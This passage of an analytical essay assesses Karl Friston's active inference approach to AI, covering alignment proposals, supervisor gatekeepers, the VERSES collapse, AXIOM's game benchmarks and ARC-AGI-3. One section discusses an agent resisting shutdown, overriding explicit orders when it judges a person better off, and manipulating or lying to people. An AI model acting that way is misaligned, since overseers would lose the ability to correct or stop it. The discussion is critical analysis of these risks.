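In a single round with a partner who is certain to cooperate, an agent does better on this score by cooperating than by defecting only if λ is above 0.4. With λ at zero, the agents mostly defected, and learning more about the partner made little difference. When both agents had a high enough λ, they kept cooperating, but an agent that cared much more than its partner was open to exploitation. The researchers set λ themselves, so curiosity about a partner helped the agents predict its behavior but didn't change how much they cared about it.

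Friston's most developed answer is that an agent should learn what people want. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which Friston co-authored, proposes agents that infer people's generative models. In active inference, those models contain people's preferences, so an agent that knew the models could act to fulfil those preferences. It would have a reason to ask clarifying questions at first, because it would be unsure what a request meant. It would also avoid outcomes that its own preferences make very improbable.

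To show how this might work, Da Costa and colleagues sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. They define a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's model, so harm is surprise in the technical sense. The robot prefers low harm and tries to resolve its uncertainty about how the person is doing. One problem with this definition is that someone who has come to expect mistreatment may be less surprised by it, and would then count as less harmed.

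They acknowledge that an agent that understands people well can manipulate them, and that even a benevolent one might tell white lies. They leave open the ethical and societal question of how to weigh several people's well-being against one another. They also say that agents able to learn other agents' models in this way have yet to be developed.

If a designer writes the preferences down, others can at least check them. Wilson and colleagues argue that an observer can inspect an active inference agent's beliefs, preferences and predictions separately and reconstruct why it acted. In the driving example, anyone who read the original preferences could work out that a 5% chance of a child isn't enough to slow the car. Nobody can read a language model's preferences from its weights in this way. Inspection is harder if the agent learns its own categories, because someone then has to work out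 what they mean. Explicit uncertainty also covers only the possibilities in the agent's model, so a car whose model doesn't include children won't account for the chance that one is behind the van.

Walters and colleagues tested a more practical arrangement, in which a second program supervises the driver. Every five steps, this gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and took over when the risk crossed a threshold. The driver has no access to the true preferences, so exploiting flaws in them is harder. Across 1,200 simulated runs of each set-up, traffic became safer even when few cars had gatekeepers. However, the researchers chose the target speed and the collision penalty by rule of thumb. The gatekeepers' simulations were also fully observable, so the experiment didn't test the problem of a hidden child.

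### Would such an agent let people switch it off?

The free energy principle describes things that keep themselves going, so one might expect a machine built on it to resist shutdown. *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, connects this worry to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Over an indefinite future, an agent can lower its expected free energy by getting better at planning and carrying out its plans. It may also come to believe that it is a free-energy-minimising agent and put that belief above any "alignment" preferences its designers gave it.

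An active inference program doesn't automatically have a preference for surviving, and the car in the example has no preference about its own existence. It could still resist shutdown if it predicted that being switched off would make it late and nobody had given it a preference for obeying. Prakash and Friston would make this problem worse by having machines bear the consequences of their own mistakes, which would give them more to lose.

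The best reply is that an agent unsure what people want can treat an order to stop as evidence that it has misunderstood them, though this works only while it remains unsure. In Da Costa and colleagues' sketch, the robot learns to obey because disobedience causes harm, and it might learn to protect itself because it has to exist to help. But it would override an explicit order if it concluded that the person would be better off. Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough. This is the kind of external constraint that Wilson and colleagues expect to stop working.

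### Paperclips and the market

Friston made a more sweeping claim in *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI*, a podcast interview that Singularity Radio released on 1 May 2023. He was discussing the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because its goal gives it no reason to stop. Friston said this is "actually disallowed under the free energy principle". He argued that systems that last stay within a characteristic range of states, and that an ecosystem that still exists in a century must have suitable constraints.

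The host, Steven Parton, wasn't convinced, and asked whether humans might be breaking the constraints that Friston was relying on. Nervous systems have had some 600 million years to build a model of their world, he said, but language and culture now let people create surroundings that no longer match that model. Friston agreed that there is a danger. He said that the principle describes a utopia but that there is also a dystopia, and that one way to get there is to change the environment faster than evolution can follow, which he called "a real concern".

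He still found it hard to imagine harmful AI products bringing it about, because he sees the market as part of natural selection. If an AI makes too many paperclips, he said, "we're not going to buy those things". He also said "no one's going to buy" a smart office that locks everyone in for their own good when it detects too much sunlight or bad air outside.

The claim about paperclips confuses whether something can last with whether it can happen. In *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, an interview about applying his theory to society, Friston describes a cancer cell as so deluded that it ignores its neighbours' space. A tumour that kills its host doesn't last either, but the principle doesn't prevent it from growing. A paperclip factory could also maintain itself while destroying everything around it.

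The mathematics of preferences supports a better version of his argument. Preferences are expressed as probabilities, which must add up to one, so if there is no limit to the number of paperclips, an agent's preference can't keep rising as the number grows. It must peak somewhere, which gives the agent a target at which to stop. The agent in the thought experiment would then no longer want ever more paperclips, though a careless designer could still give it a ruinous target.

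The market argument assumes that whoever suffers the harm is also the customer. In Friston's own example, the landlord buys the office system and the workers get locked in. The autonomous weapon in the July 2026 essay is a starker case, since an army buys it and a civilian dies. Buyers also have less incentive to pay for safety when it protects other people. The gatekeepers in Walters and colleagues' simulation, for example, also protected other road users, who wouldn't have paid for them. Markets do punish some bad products, but usually after the harm, which is little help if the first failure is very large. Liability law and regulation exist partly for these reasons.

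### Too many connections

Friston told Parton that connecting people and systems too densely was one route to dystopia that he considered a real possibility. A Markov blanket exists only if some connections are missing, because the inside and the outside must influence each other only through the boundary. If everything influences everything else directly, there are no separate things left. He compared this to a sculpture, whose beauty depends on the stone the sculptor has removed, and worried that globalisation and the ability to communicate with anybody are destroying such boundaries.

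He put it more strongly in the interview about society. "Dense connectivity is the killer," he said. "It is death." He described a healthy company as one where departments mostly leave one another alone and managers pass on what each needs to know. The leadership team, for example, doesn't chat with the lorry drivers. He argued that social media removes this structure, and that people who once chose among eight or nine political positions now split into two camps of nearly equal size. He expects a backlash of excessive regulation before society settles on something in between.

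The mathematical point is sound, but the political conclusion needs more evidence. Friston's examples include the Brexit referendum, recent American presidential elections and votes on independence, where the ballot or the electoral system already pushes voters into two camps. His interviewer, who grew up in Norway, pointed out that the country has had six or seven influential parties, although he thought social media was bringing polarisation there too.

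The warning may apply more directly to AI agents than to voters. The OpenAI agents that turned a software repository into a message board created connections that nobody planned, and one agent's mistake or bad idea can spread to the others through such a channel. Developers can restrict which agents exchange messages, whether or not the agents are curious.

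## How has the technology Friston backs performed?

Friston has worked with two companies that set out to build the kind of machine he recommends. VERSES, a Vancouver company, announced him as its chief scientist in December 2022. That month he, VERSES founders Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, and others published the white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), which proposed networks of people and active inference systems. In CDO Magazine's *Karl Friston joins VERSES as Chief Scientist* (2023), he called the post "exactly the kind of dénouement of my academic career I had hoped for". He later told VERSES that a "more banal" reason for joining was that most of his former students had gone to work there.

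Most of Friston's public criticism of language models dates from his time at VERSES, when he was promoting a rival technology. That is a good reason to look at how the rival technology has performed, though it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

VERSES launched its main product, Genius, which was meant to help businesses make predictions and decisions under uncertainty, on 30 April 2025. It focused on a few early customers, including one in finance. By the autumn, VERSES was cutting staff and had received CAD$700,000 as the first part of a new financing deal. René and Mapes resigned on 10 February 2026 for what VERSES called personal reasons.

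On 18 June 2026, VERSES announced that it was ending its AI research and development and that Friston had resigned. The company cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. David Scott, who had taken over as chief executive in February, said he had spent four months trying and failing to raise money, merge the company or sell its assets. The president and the chief technology officer also resigned, partly because the company hadn't paid some employees' wages.

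VERSES's collapse is almost no evidence about whether the free energy principle is true, since a company with a sound method can still run out of money. The collapse is weak evidence against the practical claim that active inference is ready to replace today's AI, because VERSES had three and a half years to turn active inference into a product that would support a business. Friston told Parton that the market would weed out bad AI products. By that standard the collapse counts against VERSES, although markets also reject good products that arrive too early.

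### Stanhope AI

Some investors still funded active inference. In February 2026 Paladin Capital Group invested in Stanhope AI, a London company that Friston co-founded with the neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran in 2023. Moran is its chief executive, and Friston was its chief scientist by July 2026. Paladin's *Stanhope AI Raises $8M as “Real World AI Model” Gains Momentum* describes a seed round of $8 million, led by the investment firm Frontline Ventures.

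Stanhope AI makes software for drones and robots that runs on the machine itself and, according to Paladin Capital Group, needs no training on huge datasets beforehand. That would be useful for a drone that loses its connection or meets unexpected conditions. Moran describes the software as having "a fundamental agency". International partners are testing it, and defence and aerospace organisations have shown interest. An investor at Frontline Ventures said it works safely, but the funding announcement included no figures on how often the machines complete their tasks or crash.

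When Friston and Prakash used an autonomous weapon as a warning in July 2026, Friston was chief scientist of Stanhope AI, whose backers list defence technology among the uses of its software. A military drone needn't carry weapons, but the company may still have to decide how much its machines should do without a person's approval.

### How AXIOM learns a game

The main technical evidence for the approach is AXIOM, a system that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. Researchers at VERSES and several universities described it in *AXIOM* (2025). It has no neural network. Instead, it combines four statistical models:

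- The slot model groups pixels into objects by colour and position, so that a patch of yellow pixels becomes one object with a place and a size.
- The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape. What AXIOM learns about one falling bomb then applies to the next.
- The transition model holds a stock of simple motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing, which all objects share.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion an object will follow next and whether the player will gain or lose a point. It uses the object's position and speed, the nearest other object and the player's action.

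The models grow as the game goes on. For each new observation, AXIOM calculates how well the existing components of a model explain it. If even the best one scores below a threshold, AXIOM adds a component. For example, the first time a ball bounces off a paddle, the model may have no component that predicts the bounce, so AXIOM adds one.

If AXIOM only added components, it would end up with a long list of single events. So every 500 frames it tries merging pairs of similar components in the recurrent model, and keeps a merger if the model predicts points and motions at least as well as before. For example, if the player has missed the ball at several places along the bottom of the screen and lost a point each time, merging those events makes AXIOM predict a lost point anywhere along the bottom, including places where the ball has never landed. In a game about collecting gold, switching off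 the mergers cut AXIOM's score from 190 to 45.

To choose a move, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long. It scores them by predicted reward plus a small bonus for information gain, carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, and then plans again. AXIOM therefore meets Friston's definition of an agent.

### AXIOM's scores

The researchers built ten small games with the help of a language model. A player gains a point for each success and loses one for each failure. They compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems: DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game with a neural network, and BBF, which learns what to do without such a model. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each game, and the table gives its total points over those steps, averaged over ten runs.

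| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF | AXIOM without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly through gaps) | −90 | −114 | −90 | −71 |
| Bounce (like Pong) | 27 | 14 | −1 | 8 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −27 | −48 | −7 |
| Drive (dodge other cars) | −49 | −45 | −37 | −32 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 35 | 101 | 190 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, dodge rocks) | 182 | 60 | 86 | 200 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −21 | −26 | 207 |
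| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 6 | 4 | 216 |
| Impact (like Breakout) | 189 | 168 | 122 | 181 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −55 | −96 | −43 |

AXIOM beat DreamerV3 in seven games, tied in one and lost in two. Its leads in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt were large, but in the other three wins the typical ranges of the two systems' results overlapped. The researchers write that AXIOM did at least as well as both rivals in every game, but it had the lowest score of the three in Cross and Drive.

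AXIOM is also small and needs fairly little computing time. It has at most 1.6 million parameters (the numbers a system adjusts as it learns), compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. It needed about 30 minutes per game on one graphics processor. BBF took about as long, and DreamerV3 took two and a half hours.

These figures are less striking than the company's publicity. In October 2025 VERSES reported Friston as saying that its system had performed 60% better than other leading methods in a recent demonstration, with 3% of the computing power. VERSES didn't name the demonstration. If the system was AXIOM, it took 80% less training time than DreamerV3 but no less than BBF. VERSES also announced that AXIOM had beaten "Google's top AI", but DreamerV3 is a research system for games and control tasks, and Google's most capable models are the Gemini language models.

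The games also suit AXIOM unusually well. They consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and affect one another only occasionally, and AXIOM's designers built it around those assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions by hand, and they leave harder games, such as Atari games or Minecraft, to future work. The results are good evidence that a program with suitable assumptions can learn quickly from little data, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has to find its way around a city or run an office, where nobody can list the relevant kinds of object in advance. The researchers have published the code and the games, so other groups can repeat the comparison and try games that suit AXIOM less well.

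### What curiosity did for AXIOM

When the researchers removed the information bonus, AXIOM scored higher in eight of the ten games, though often only slightly. They explain that collisions are informative at first, so a player with the bonus seeks them out and loses points. This is a real instance of the problem of the car and the parked van, in which a crash also provides information.

In Cross, however, the version without curiosity got the best score without learning to cross the road. It stopped trying after a few collisions, and a player who stays on the pavement loses nothing. The curious version kept trying and kept getting hit. Curiosity might have helped in a longer game, and the researchers expect it to matter more in tasks where useful discoveries are hard to make. With a real vehicle, developers would still have to confine the early collisions to simulation.

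### Built-in or learned models?

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus joined Friston for a public discussion at an active inference workshop in Montreal in October 2025. In the remarks VERSES chose to publish, Marcus complained that many machine learning researchers have a "violent aversion" to building innate structure into their models, and praised VERSES for not sharing it. He agreed with Friston that AI needs agency and representations of uncertainty, and that language models won't provide them.

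Marcus and the AXIOM researchers seem to differ on how much structure designers should supply. Marcus sees built-in structure as a strength, while the researchers list their hand-made assumptions as a limitation and hope later systems will discover such assumptions from data. Friston told VERSES that autumn that he wants systems to work out the rules of a problem for themselves, as a scientist does by choosing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses. René had gone further that October by endorsing the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton's advice that designers stop programming in what they think they know.

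AXIOM's results support Marcus's view for now. In one variant, the researchers set by hand how close two objects must be to affect each other, instead of letting AXIOM learn it. The average score rose in nine of the ten games. But they had to tune the distance to the game, and this kind of tuning becomes laborious when an agent faces thousands of different situations.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, took the other side in a debate with Friston that VERSES lists among its videos. LeCun agrees with Friston that a machine needs a model of the world to plan, and that predicting text is not enough. But he wants deep neural networks to learn that model from data. One advantage is that nobody has to specify what an object looks like. AXIOM can find a yellow square by its colour, but it would have much more trouble finding a pedestrian in a striped coat who is half hidden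 by a van.

AXIOM learned several games much faster than DreamerV3, a learned world model of roughly the kind LeCun favours. After 100,000 steps in Hunt, BBF matched what AXIOM had achieved in 10,000, while DreamerV3 had barely improved on random play. BBF and DreamerV3 both learned Gold but levelled off below AXIOM. A comparison on camera images, where AXIOM's assumptions fit less well, would settle more of the argument.

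### ARC-AGI-3

Friston has also proposed combining AXIOM with language models. According to the description of *How the Free Energy Principle Could Rewrite AI*, an Eye on AI podcast interview released on 19 November 2025, he and the host Craig Smith discussed how AXIOM could sit "beside or beneath" a language model. Because AXIOM represents its uncertainty explicitly, this might reduce false answers in high-stakes work. The proposal is more modest than replacing language models, and more plausible, because AXIOM can't read or write.

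Friston still doubted that conventional AI could explore. In December 2025 VERSES reported his view that machine learning can't really "learn to be curious", because it doesn't recognise what it doesn't know. On this view, a robot exploring a city wouldn't realise it was lost.

A good test of this came a few months later, when François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the score also reflects how efficiently a player learns compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Friston discussed the benchmark with the technology news site Diginomica in March, when those scores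 seemed to support him.

Agents built on language models soon scored much higher. On the day of the launch, Symbolica (2026) reported a score of 36% on the public games for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that had scored about 0.2% on its own. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* included three language-model agents with scores of 99.0%, 99.9% and 100%, the cheapest of which cost $400. Developers can study the public games while they build their agents, so ARC Prize's hidden games are a stricter test, but the rise from under 1% to 100% was measured on the same public set.

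The best agents succeeded by doing much of what Friston recommends. One writes a program to simulate the game, checks that program and uses it to plan. Another can't make its next move until it has shown that its guesses about the rules fit everything it has seen. The language model proposes the rules and corrects them when they fail. These results support Friston's view that an agent needs an explicit model it can test, but they are also strong evidence that agents built on language models can explore, which he had doubted. They show that judging a language model without the software around it can be misleading.

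Active inference has one notable result on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. AIX Global Innovations, which describes its Seed IQ system as based on active inference, reports in *ARC AGI 3 General Intelligence Benchmark* that Seed IQ completed all 20 levels of the three games available before the launch. It used 536 actions, compared with 528 for the best human players. When ARC Prize made the games harder, Seed IQ completed them again with a score of 95%, while other AI agents were close to zero. That was impressive in March, but the launch version has 25 public games, and language-model agents have since done as well or better on the whole set. No description on the community leaderboard, where the latest entry is dated 29 July 2026, mentions active inference. VERSES's AXIOM would be an obvious candidate, but the company ended its AI research less than three months after ARC-AGI-3 came out.
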